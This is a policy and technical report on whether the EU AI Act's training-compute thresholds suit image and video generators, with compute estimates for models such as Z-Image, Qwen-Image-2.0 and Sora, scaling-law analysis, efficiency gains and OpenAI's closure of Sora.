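Gupta and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that risk comes from the combination of a model, its data and its use. A small model with the right data can outperform a large one. They compared two models on a test of finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes, a skill that can be used to assess damaged buildings or select military targets. The smaller model scored 81.7, while the other, with about 18 times as many parameters, scored 73.4. The test didn't involve generating images, but the argument also applies to image generators. With a couple of dozen photographs of a classmate, someone can fine-tune a freely available image model to make fake pictures of that person, using a tiny fraction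 of the original training compute.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because some risks, such as those from bias, become serious when use is widespread. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, objects that compute thresholds do not fit the rest of the AI Act. Legislators first designed the Act around the context in which people use AI, regardless of the technology, and added the thresholds after ChatGPT appeared.

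### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede to critics that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, more training compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to make it more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier, but none of these links is reliable. They still defend using compute because a regulator has to decide early which models to look at, and better measures are usually available too late.

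A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, so a regulator can require protection against theft during the run. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until it is at least partly trained, and they take much more work. A cloud provider can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the data or the design. A compute threshold is hard to evade because, with a given method, less training means a worse model, whereas a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

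Heim and Koessler want to use the threshold only as a first filter. Exceeding it should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should mostly determine which safeguards the developer needs. Developers could drop early precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Other regulators work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant is above a certain level. In the EU, online platforms have to assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users.

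This answers part of Hooker's criticism, since a filter can be useful without measuring risk accurately. Heim and Koessler expect efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which leaves regulators time to adjust the threshold. They also agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They think rules on copyright and privacy should apply to all general-purpose models, and rules against discrimination should mainly apply to particular uses, such as hiring.

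The defence fits the 10^25 presumption better than the 10^23 criterion, because the presumption leads to an evaluation and a developer can contest it. The 10^23 criterion helps decide whether the copyright duties apply, and Heim and Koessler would not tie those duties to compute.

They also argue that a separate threshold for specialised models makes sense only if more compute reliably brings more capability and risk in that field, and if few enough developers exceed the threshold for a regulator to handle. They doubt that biological models meet these conditions and do not consider image or video models.

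The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also prepared for the Commission's research centre, describes how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and to verify training runs, including ones that developers do not declare.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for, which measurement can't settle. The rest depends on facts about image and video models.

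The most basic question is whether training runs for image and video generators are still growing. If they have levelled off, they give little reason to raise a threshold, even if language models keep growing. Another question is whether larger runs still produce clearly better images and videos. If they don't, developers have less reason to pay for them, and compute becomes a poor way to identify capable models as well as risky ones.

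Compute per output matters because existing thresholds don't count it, as *Beyond Training* (2026) confirms. If a developer gets better results by generating eight images for each request and keeping the best, the service uses eight times as much compute per request, but the model's regulated total stays the same. If compute per output is falling instead, the same chips can produce more images, including harmful ones.

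Two equally good image generators could also fall on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOP depending on which operations count towards the training total. *Beyond Training* cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of other models.

The last question is whether image and video models trained with more compute do more harm. If a small model can produce a convincing fake as easily as a large one, raising or lowering the threshold will do little to prevent such fakes.

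## Whether the training compute of image and video models is still rising

The largest image and video generators take more compute to train than the largest did in 2021, but there are too few public figures to show how quickly the totals are growing. For image models, the figures fit a slow rise or no rise. Few developers publish a FLOP total, so outsiders must estimate it from the chips used, or from the size of the model and its training data. Outsiders don't have either kind of information for the best-known video models.

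### Estimating compute from the hardware

If a developer reveals how many chip-hours a run took, outsiders can reverse the conversion from FLOP to chip-hours, as the Commission did for the one image model in its sample. Suppose a run takes 300,000 hours on chips with a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second, at 40% utilisation:

300,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about four times the EU's lower threshold and less than a twentieth of the upper one.

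Z-Image, an open image model that Alibaba released in November 2025, is almost exactly this case. According to *Z-Image* (2025), training took 314,000 hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The developers used 147,500 of those hours on small pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, 142,500 on pictures of many sizes and image editing, and 24,000 on later stages that refine the model. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model is almost certainly over the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, since utilisation would have to be under 9% for the total to fall below it. The later stages took nearly 8% of the hours, compared with the 1% that Heim and Koessler considered typical in 2024.

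Utilisation is the weak point of this method, because outsiders usually have to assume it. *EngGPT2* (2026) calculates a language model's training compute to see how the EU would classify it. Training took about 250,000 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on A100 chips. At an assumed 40% utilisation, that would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the lower threshold. But the developers measured an average utilisation of only about 21% and calculated a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the threshold.

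Engineering choices can greatly change the number of chip-hours a training run takes. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of a memory-saving technique in which the chip discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. For Qwen-Image, a larger Alibaba model, the technique reduced memory use by 11% but lengthened each training step from 2 seconds to 7.5, so the same training would have taken almost four times as many chip-hours. The developers therefore decided not to use it. Z-Image's developers did use it, so 40% may be too high for their run. At 20%, the run's total would be 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

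### Estimating compute from the model and its data

The other method needs no information about chips. At six operations per parameter for each token, it gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The number of tokens processed in training is the number of training steps times the number of images in each step times the number of tokens in each image, so an image counts again each time it is used. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate this for the successor to Qwen-Image. The new model's autoencoder shrinks each side of an image sixteenfold. If each point of the resulting grid is one token, an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 tokens and one of 2,048 by 2,048 has 16,384.

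| Stage | Steps | Images per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 700,000 | 32,000 at 256 pixels or 16,000 at 512 | 5.7 to 11.5 trillion |
| Continual pre-training | 250,000 | 16,000 at 512 pixels, 8,000 at 1,024 or 4,000 at 2,048 | 4.1 to 16.4 trillion |
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 | As above | 0.2 to 0.7 trillion |

The total is between 10 and 28.5 trillion tokens, depending on how many steps used each picture size. Some training examples are editing tasks, which also include the original picture and would add to the total.

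The model's parameter count is missing. If it has 20 billion parameters, like its predecessor Qwen-Image, training took between 1.2 × 10^24 and 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even without the parameter count, the token count is enough to place the model between the EU's two thresholds. It would need fewer than 1.7 billion parameters to stay under 10^23 FLOP, which is very small for a leading image model, and at least 58 billion to reach 10^25.

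The two methods can be used to check each other. At 40% utilisation, the first stage of Z-Image's training would have used 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Ignoring the captions, that is enough for a model with Z-Image's 6.15 billion parameters to process about 22 billion small pictures. Qwen-Image-2.0's first stage involved between 11 and 22 billion pictures, so the estimate for Z-Image is at least plausible.

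For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should include only the parameters that each token uses. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion of them per token, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). Using all 80 billion in the formula would overestimate the compute about sixfold.

For video, the formula gives too low a figure because it leaves out the work of comparing every token with every other. *Wan* (2025), the report on a family of open video models from Alibaba, includes an expression for this work. For each training example it comes to:

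12 × layers × width × tokens²

Z-Image has 30 layers and a width of 3,840, meaning it represents each token with 3,840 numbers. The table shows the compute a network of that shape would need for one training example of each kind. The video clip is five seconds long and has 81 frames.

| Training example | Tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens | Comparing tokens | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
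| Image, 256 × 256 pixels | 256 | 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP | 9.1 × 10^10 FLOP | 1% |
| Image, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 4,096 | 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP | 15% |
| Clip, 1,280 × 720 pixels | 75,600 | 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP | 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP | 283% |

The short formula is therefore good enough for images, but for a high-resolution clip it gives only about a quarter of the actual compute. The error over a whole training run is smaller, because developers do much of the training on images and small clips. The formula also omits the text encoder and the autoencoder, which run during training with fixed parameters and account for less than 15% of the computation in Wan's case.

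### Image models since 2021

The table below lists text-to-image models whose training compute is known or estimated. A figure is "reported" if the developer published it and "derived" if it follows from published details, assuming 40% utilisation where the developer gave only chip-hours. It is "guessed" if an important quantity is missing. The figures up to and including Stable Diffusion 3 come from Epoch AI.

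| Date | Model | Developer | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL-E | OpenAI | 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP | Derived |
| May 2021 | CogView | Tsinghua University, Alibaba | 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP | Derived |
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 | OpenAI | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Derived |
| April 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Runway and two German universities | 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP | Derived |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Google | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Derived |
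| June 2022 | Parti | Google | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Derived |
| February 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stability AI | 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP | Reported |
| December 2024 | Switti | Yandex | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | Derived |
| August 2025 | Qwen-Image | Alibaba | Probably above 10^23 FLOP | Guessed |
| September 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | About 10^23 FLOP or more | Guessed |
| November 2025 | Z-Image | Alibaba | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Derived |
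| May 2026 | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Alibaba | 1.2 to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Guessed |
| November 2026 | Asuka-FM | Not stated | 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP | Derived |

Two image models had already passed 10^23 FLOP in 2022, DALL·E 2 and Parti. None in the table comes close to 10^25.

Models from the same period differ enormously in training compute. Google released Imagen and Parti within about a month of each other, and Parti took 34 times as much compute. *Switti* (2024) describes a model that took about 37,000 A100 hours, a small fraction of what Z-Image took a year later. *Asuka-FM* (2026) reports training a model with 0.21 billion parameters on a single gaming card, an RTX 4090, in 149 hours for $49.17. At the card's peak speed of about 165 trillion operations a second, that is roughly 1/13,000 of Z-Image's total compute. Any trend therefore depends heavily on which models one includes.

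The guesses for Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0 start from the size of their training sets. Alibaba collected "billions of image-text pairs" for Qwen-Image. The model has 20 billion parameters, so training it once on 3.3 billion images at the smallest size used takes 10^23 FLOP. The final stage used images of up to 1,328 by 1,328 pixels, and at that size about 120 million images would be enough to reach 10^23 FLOP. *Image & Video Generation Models*, a personal online compilation, puts the training set at 5.6 billion pairs but gives no source for the number. If that is right, one pass at the smallest size takes 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

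HunyuanImage 3.0 also trained on billions of images in its first stage, and about five billion would bring its training compute to 10^23 FLOP. This estimate excludes the compute used to train the language model Tencent built it on.

### Video models, and how Epoch AI judged the closed ones

| Date | Model | Developer | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | NÜWA (images and video) | Microsoft, Peking University | 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP | Derived |
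| February 2024 | Sora | OpenAI | Above 10^25 FLOP | Guessed |
| October 2024 | Movie Gen Video | Meta | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or slightly under 10^25 | Derived or reported |
| December 2024 | Veo 2 | Google DeepMind | Above 10^25 FLOP | Guessed |
| March 2025 | Wan, 14-billion-parameter version | Alibaba | Probably above 10^23 FLOP | Guessed |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | Google DeepMind | Above 10^25 FLOP | Guessed |
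| Judged in mid-2025 | Kling | Kuaishou | Possibly above 10^25 FLOP | Guessed |
| Judged in mid-2025 | Seedance | ByteDance | Possibly above 10^25 FLOP | Guessed |

Even a modest amount of video training takes a model over 10^23 FLOP. Wan, which has 14 billion parameters, would reach that total after training on about 16 million five-second clips at 1,280 by 720 pixels, not counting the compute used to compare tokens. At 192 pixels, the smallest size its developers used for video, it would need about 390 million clips. The developers also trained the model on a large number of images before adding video.

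The higher figures come from a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. It contained 33 models, including three video generators (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3). For some language models without published details, the researchers estimated compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute they knew. Image and video developers share no standard benchmarks, so the researchers looked at user preferences and at how much computing hardware each company had.

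The researchers compared other video models with Meta's Movie Gen. They assumed that a model which came out within a year of it and performed worse had probably used less compute. Sora and Veo 2 performed better than Movie Gen in user tests and on leaderboards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more hardware than Meta, so the researchers concluded that both models had probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. They put Veo 3 above 10^25 FLOP for the same reasons, and labelled all three judgements "speculative". They thought the other leading video models had used less than 10^25 FLOP, but could not rule out that Kling or Seedance had used more, because both performed so well.

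One problem with judging Sora's training compute by Movie Gen's is that Epoch AI gives two different figures for Movie Gen. Its explanation of the list puts the figure slightly under 10^25 FLOP, in which case a better model from a company with more chips could easily have crossed 10^25. Its separate table of training compute gives 1.6 × 10^24, in which case Sora would have needed more than six times as much compute as Movie Gen to cross it. Better results alone are weak evidence for such a large difference.

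Inferring compute from quality is also risky, even with good benchmarks. When the researchers tested their method on language models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The researchers could overestimate the compute of an efficient video model in the same way, and there is no similar test of their judgements about video.

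The researchers used Stable Diffusion 3 as the reference point for image models. Recraft V3, from a much smaller company, was near the top of the leaderboards, but they thought its developer had too little hardware to use 10^25 FLOP. They placed no image model above that threshold. Their reasoning is sensible, but it implies that a model can be among the best without a huge training run. Much of the case for placing Sora and Veo above the threshold also rests on how much hardware their developers have, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have used less compute than that hardware allowed.

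The evidence therefore suggests that the leading closed video models may have passed the EU's upper threshold, but it is too weak to show whether any particular model did. The list is also well over a year old and predates Sora 2.

### How language models pulled away

Until 2020, the largest vision and language models took similar amounts of compute to train, according to Epoch AI. In late 2019, for example, Google's image-recognition model Noisy Student took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP and its language model T5-11B took 3.3 × 10^22. In May 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23. The compute used to train language models kept growing quickly, and vision models that handle no language never caught up.

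That comparison understates the compute of image generators because the vision series consists mostly of recognition models. The series omits DALL-E and Parti, for example, and Parti used more than twice as much training compute as ViT-22B, Google's large recognition model of 2023. The next table compares generators with the largest model of any kind at the time.

| Date | Image or video generator | Largest model to date | How many times larger |
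|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL-E, 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 |
| June 2022 | Parti, 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 |
| February 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3, 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 |
| October 2024 | Movie Gen Video, 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 31 |
| November 2025 | Z-Image, 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP (July 2025) | 1,100 |

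In 2022, the training compute of the largest image generator was within a factor of five of the largest language model's. By late 2025, the largest language model had used more than a thousand times as much as Z-Image, though Z-Image is a poor stand-in for the largest image models because its developers set out to keep the cost low. Even compared with Qwen-Image-2.0, Grok 4 used 150 to 420 times as much compute, if Qwen-Image-2.0 has 20 billion parameters.

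Video generators are closer to large language models in training compute. If Sora and Veo did pass 10^25 FLOP, they are in the range of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Most of the largest recent models, including Grok 4, handle images as well as text, and some also generate images. Part of the growth in compute used for visual training may therefore be counted in these models' totals.

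### How fast the totals are growing

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.7-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The calculation covers 428 models, most of which do not generate images.

The same calculation for image generators gives a much lower rate. The table of image models contains nine reported or derived totals above 10^22 FLOP, and a line fitted to their logarithms implies that compute grows by a factor of about 1.2 a year. The 90% interval runs from 0.65 to 2.1, which is consistent with compute falling by a third every year or doubling. Adding Qwen-Image-2.0 at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, near the middle of its range, raises the factor to 1.5, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.6. Adding Asuka-FM instead, which was trained in a week on a gaming card, makes the fitted line fall by almost half each year. One run that small should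 not decide the trend, which is a good reason to look at large runs separately, but the cut-off at 10^22 is itself a choice.

The largest known run at each date is arguably more relevant to a threshold. From DALL-E to Parti, that record rose elevenfold in less than a year and a half, or about fivefold a year. It then did not rise for years. Z-Image came more than three years after Parti and used slightly less compute. Qwen-Image-2.0 probably used two to seven times as much compute as Parti, an increase of only 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year since 2022.

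For video, NÜWA and Movie Gen are the only two models in the table whose compute figures are more than guesses. Between them, compute grew 6.6-fold a year if Movie Gen took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and about twelvefold a year if it took almost 10^25. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially since NÜWA was an early research system and Meta built Movie Gen with the resources of one of the largest technology companies. Sora and the two Veo models can't be used to estimate growth, because "above 10^25" could mean slightly above or ten times as much.

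The estimated growth rate depends more on which models are compared than on errors in the individual compute estimates. If the totals for DALL-E and Z-Image were each wrong by up to a factor of two, growth between them would be between 1.2- and 2.1-fold a year, still well below the rate for AI models in general.

Secrecy probably distorts the measured trend more than either. In 2021 and 2022, outsiders could estimate the compute of the leading image models from OpenAI and Google. Most of the later figures come from open models, while the companies with the most chips have published much less. Developers also have more reason to publish a total when it is impressively small, as Alibaba did with Z-Image. Both pull the recent figures down, so the apparent pause after 2022 may reflect reduced disclosure. The true growth rate for image models is probably higher than 1.2-fold, but the public figures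 are not enough to estimate how much higher.

These figures don't justify applying the growth rate of language models to image generators. For a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the growth rate hardly matters any more, because the larger image models have been passing that level since 2022.

The AI Office can measure the trend better than outsiders can, because it can ask providers for unpublished compute totals.

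## Whether larger training runs still pay

More compute still makes image and video generators better at the task they train on, and researchers can predict by how much. But each tenfold increase brings a small improvement, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same quality with less compute. Whether training runs keep growing therefore depends on which improvements customers notice and will pay for. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to stop selling video generation, while its main rivals stayed in the market.

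### The power law between compute and loss

A diffusion model's loss is the average squared difference between the direction v that the network estimates and the correct one. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates this loss to training compute C:

loss = A × C^(−α) + β

Here A and α are positive numbers, and β is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because noise hides part of the image and no network can recover it. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the rest of the error by 10^(−α), which reduces it by about 21% if α is 0.1 but only about 2% if α is 0.01.

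Researchers fit the formula by training models of several sizes and recording the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. They also use these runs to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. For language models, the usual advice is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

The studies from 2024 used little compute. In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), working partly at Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling, fitted a scaling law to four video models with at most 260 million parameters. They tested it on a run that used almost a hundred times as much compute as the largest budget at which they had searched for the best model size, and the prediction was off by 0.15%. They also found that video models are unusually sensitive to the learning rate and the batch size, two settings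 that control how each training step changes the parameters. If these are badly chosen, the fitted law gives a model size that is much too large. Tencent used the same approach to plan a product. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes seven test models, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, whose results guided the choice of model and dataset size.

In the summer of 2026, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (*Abra*) trained six image models at the video company Luma AI, with up to about 10^22 FLOP each. They found that compute for image models is best split between data and model size at around 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the figure for language models. That summer, Ge, Jiang and colleagues at Adobe (*Chimera*) fitted separate scaling laws for images and for video, using 29 model sizes.

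| Study | Output | Largest run used in the fit | Best model size grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 2024 | Video | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | C^0.41 |
| Chickering and colleagues, 2026 | Images, 512 pixels | About 10^22 FLOP | C^0.50 |
| Ge and colleagues, 2026 | Images, 256 pixels | 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP | C^0.48 to C^0.52 |
| Ge and colleagues, 2026 | Video, 180 pixels high | 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP | C^0.53 to C^0.56 |

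An exponent of 0.5 means that a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens. The exponents for video vary more than those for images, so it is less clear how a developer should divide extra compute between model size and training tokens for a video model. The largest of the runs behind these exponents used a tenth of the compute at the EU's lower threshold and a thousandth of the compute at the upper one, so any claim about returns near the thresholds extrapolates well beyond the data.

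### What ten times the compute buys

Ge and colleagues published a formula for images with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = 0.126 + 5.28 × N^(−0.315) + 33.8 × D^(−0.336)

For each training budget (6 × N × D), one combination of parameters (N) and tokens (D) gives the lowest loss. With 10^22 FLOP, it is 4.7 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens, and the loss is 0.1352. With ten times as much compute, the best N and D both roughly triple and the loss falls by 2.1%, to 0.1323. The table continues the calculation up to the EU's upper threshold.

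| Training compute | Chip time at $2 per H100 hour | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $14,000 | 4.7 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.1352 | |
| 10^23 FLOP | $139,000 | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.1323 | −2.1% |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | 51 billion | 3.3 trillion | 0.1303 | −1.5% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $13.9 million | 166 billion | 10 trillion | 0.1290 | −1.0% |

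Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 31% of the loss above the floor. Total loss falls by less each time because the floor of 0.126 already makes up 93% of it at 10^22 FLOP. The corresponding formula for video gives a slightly larger drop in total loss, 2.4%, between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

Chickering and colleagues' curve is more encouraging for anyone planning a large run. It has an α of 0.014 and almost no floor, so each tenfold increase in compute keeps cutting the loss by about 3%. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) found the same exponent and a low floor of 0.015. However, the floor is very hard to estimate. When Chickering and colleagues included their smallest model in the fit, the estimate rose from 0.005 to 0.387, about two-thirds of the loss at 10^22 FLOP. Both versions fit the existing runs and predict a drop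 of about 3% for the next tenfold increase, but they differ on how much further the loss can fall after that.

Training for longer also lets a developer use a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. Chickering and colleagues found that image models perform almost as well when they are smaller than the ideal size and train on more data. Doubling the tokens per parameter at the same training compute makes the model 29% smaller and raises the loss by less than 0.5%, which a somewhat longer run can make up. A company that expects to generate billions of images may therefore increase training compute to reduce its running costs, even if its pictures get no better.

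### Whether people prefer the results

A 2% drop in loss is not visible to someone looking at a picture. The best evidence that lower loss leads to better pictures comes from the Stable Diffusion 3 paper. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that loss on unseen images correlated closely with scores on two automatic benchmarks and with human raters' preferences. It also reports no sign that the gains were levelling off for either images or video. But the model took only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and the best models have improved a lot since then.

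More recent work suggests the link is looser. Chickering and colleagues measured their models with several standard scores, most of which compare the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. All improved predictably with compute, and some improved much faster than the loss. For a score called KID, where lower is better, the fitted exponent was about 0.11, so ten times the compute lowers the score by about 22%. But for a given amount of compute, some scores were better with more data and others with a larger model. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar conflict in models that predict an image pixel by pixel, where completing pictures well required more data than minimising the loss did.

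It is also unclear how well these scores reflect people's taste. *Pixel-Space Post-Training of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) says that FID, the oldest and most widely used, does not correlate well with what people prefer, and uses human raters instead. Benchmarks that check whether an image follows its prompt also have limits. On GenEval, which tests things like the number, colour and position of objects, Adobe's Chimera scored 0.82, the same as a fast version of Alibaba's Z-Image that took about twenty times as much chip time to train. Adobe's methods are probably more efficient, and the benchmark probably also misses some of the gains from the extra training.

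A video model can have a lower loss than another and still perform worse at its task. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained video models on a task with a single right answer. Each model was given a picture of a solved two-by-two-by-two Rubik's Cube and a list of nine moves, and had to generate a video of the moves. The camera showed only three faces, so the model had to track the hidden colours. After training on 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model, but it got all the visible colours right in only 3.7% of the frames they checked, compared with 41% for the smaller model.

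The large model overtook the small one with more training, reaching 83.7% after about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Guo and colleagues also found that a mid-sized model learned to draw a convincing cube early on but needed about 17 times as much compute before it first got the colours right in one test example. If commercial video models behave the same way, more compute will keep improving them after the picture already looks good. That improvement would matter mainly to customers who need events in the video to be correct, such as robotics companies, and may not matter to people scrolling through short clips.

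### Reaching the same quality for less

Developers can also improve results without larger runs, for example by writing better captions. Web pictures often come with short or irrelevant text, from which a model learns little about how words relate to images. *Lens* (2026) used a language model to write new captions, averaging 109 words, for 800 million pictures. Training took 192,000 hours on A100 chips, compared with 314,000 hours on the much faster H800 for Z-Image. At the chips' peak speeds, Lens used about a fifth of Z-Image's compute. Like the image model in the Commission's sample, Lens falls just below or just above the EU's lower threshold, depending on the assumed utilisation. The saving cannot be credited to captions alone, because Lens is also a smaller model and includes other changes to speed up learning. There is no separate figure for the effect of filtering out poor pictures.

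If an autoencoder shrinks each side of an image by twice as much and the patch size stays the same, the network processes a quarter as many tokens and uses at most a quarter of the compute per picture. This calculation does not account for image quality, and the decoder, which has to restore the missing detail, may get faces or small lettering wrong. Developers can save a smaller amount of compute by having the autoencoder compress every training picture once, before training starts. For *Asuka-FM*, the small model trained on a gaming card, this took 12 hours and cost $4.03, and the training run could then reuse the stored latents.

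Most developers train on small pictures first. Based on the figures for Z-Image's network, a training pass over a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture takes about 18 times as much compute as one over a 256 by 256 pixel picture. The model can learn what objects look like from the small pictures and needs the large ones mostly for fine detail. *i1* (2026) reports that, for one openly documented model, training at 512 pixels greatly improved scores on two benchmarks, while the final stage at 1,024 pixels barely changed them. A developer that cares about such scores could cut the last stage short, although customers who print or enlarge pictures would probably notice.

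Ge and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of changes to the network itself. They trained several models with about two billion active parameters on the same data and recorded how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 0.149.

| Model | Compute to reach the same loss | Saving compared with Wan's design |
|---|---|---|
| Design of Alibaba's Wan | 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP | |
| Design of Alibaba's Z-Image | 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 times |
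| Chimera without sparse experts | 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.7 times |
| With sparse experts | 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.4 times |
| With extra paths between layers as well | 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.9 times |
| With better training settings as well | 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 6.8 times |

Sparse expert layers, which run only part of the network for each token, cut the compute by a factor of about 1.5. They suit long videos especially well, according to *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), because a video can have more than a million tokens. The largest single gain in the table, a factor of 2.4, came from choosing the learning rate and similar settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. A regulator would have almost no way to detect this, because it changes neither the data nor the number of operations per step.

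The whole recipe would cut a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP to about 7 × 10^22, moving it from above the EU's lower threshold to below it. The comparison used runs of at most 5 × 10^20 FLOP, so the reduction may differ at a larger scale. It also can't simply be multiplied by the reductions from captions or compression, because each team started from a different baseline.

Developers can reuse parts that someone else has already trained, most often the text encoder. *Know, then Draw* (2026) describes eight image models trained from scratch except for the text encoder, which was kept fixed. Because all eight runs used a fixed encoder, they do not show how much compute reusing one saves.

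Some methods that reduce training compute make each image slower to generate. *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) describes models that generate a rough visual plan before the picture. One such model matched the original version's quality, as measured by FID, after about 904 chip-hours of training instead of 1,520, a saving of 40%. Planning adds two to eight seconds to each image a user requests.

Developers can use any of these savings to spend less or to train a better model for the same money. Qwen-Image-2.0's large token count suggests that some still choose to scale up.

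### Limits on data

A larger training run is only useful if there is enough data. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP calls for an image model with about 91 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or 18 billion pictures at 512 by 512 pixels. A model can learn from the same picture several times, so the pictures don't all have to be different. Chickering and colleagues passed over their data almost eight times in their longest run, and they cite earlier work which found that repetition harms diffusion models much less than language models. With eight passes, about 2.2 billion different pictures would be enough, and Alibaba and Tencent already train on billions.

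Good video is scarcer than good images. Ge and colleagues limited the share of video in their experiments partly because there is usually less of it, and they wanted to avoid repeating clips. Within that limit, every increase in the share of video improved the models' results on video. Their formula suggests that a video model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 570 million five-second clips, or 800,000 hours, at a very low resolution. This is a rough estimate because it extends the formula a thousandfold. Google and ByteDance, which own YouTube and TikTok, have far more footage. A small company would have to license footage or collect it from the web.

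Repeating data stops helping beyond some point. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a formula, not specific to video, in which a fixed pool of data limits how large a model is worth training. Past that limit, a larger model starts to memorise its examples, and a developer with more compute should train a smaller model for longer. A company short of clips would therefore have less reason to build a bigger video model, even if it had plenty of chips.

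Copyright may limit training data more than the amount of footage available does. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had planned to train on Disney's footage under a partnership that ended when Sora did.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video generator. The app and website were to shut on 26 April and the API on 24 September. OpenAI also dropped plans for video in ChatGPT, so it was leaving the video-generation market.

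OpenAI said it was discontinuing Sora mainly because it needed the chips. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* describes Sora as a heavy user of compute when all the leading AI companies were short of it. A week earlier, the head of OpenAI's applications business, Fidji Simo, had told staff to put aside "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. That article also cites Sora's legal risks, such as complaints from the estates of dead celebrities, and OpenAI's possible stock market listing. Before the announcement, the company had reportedly moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and business products.

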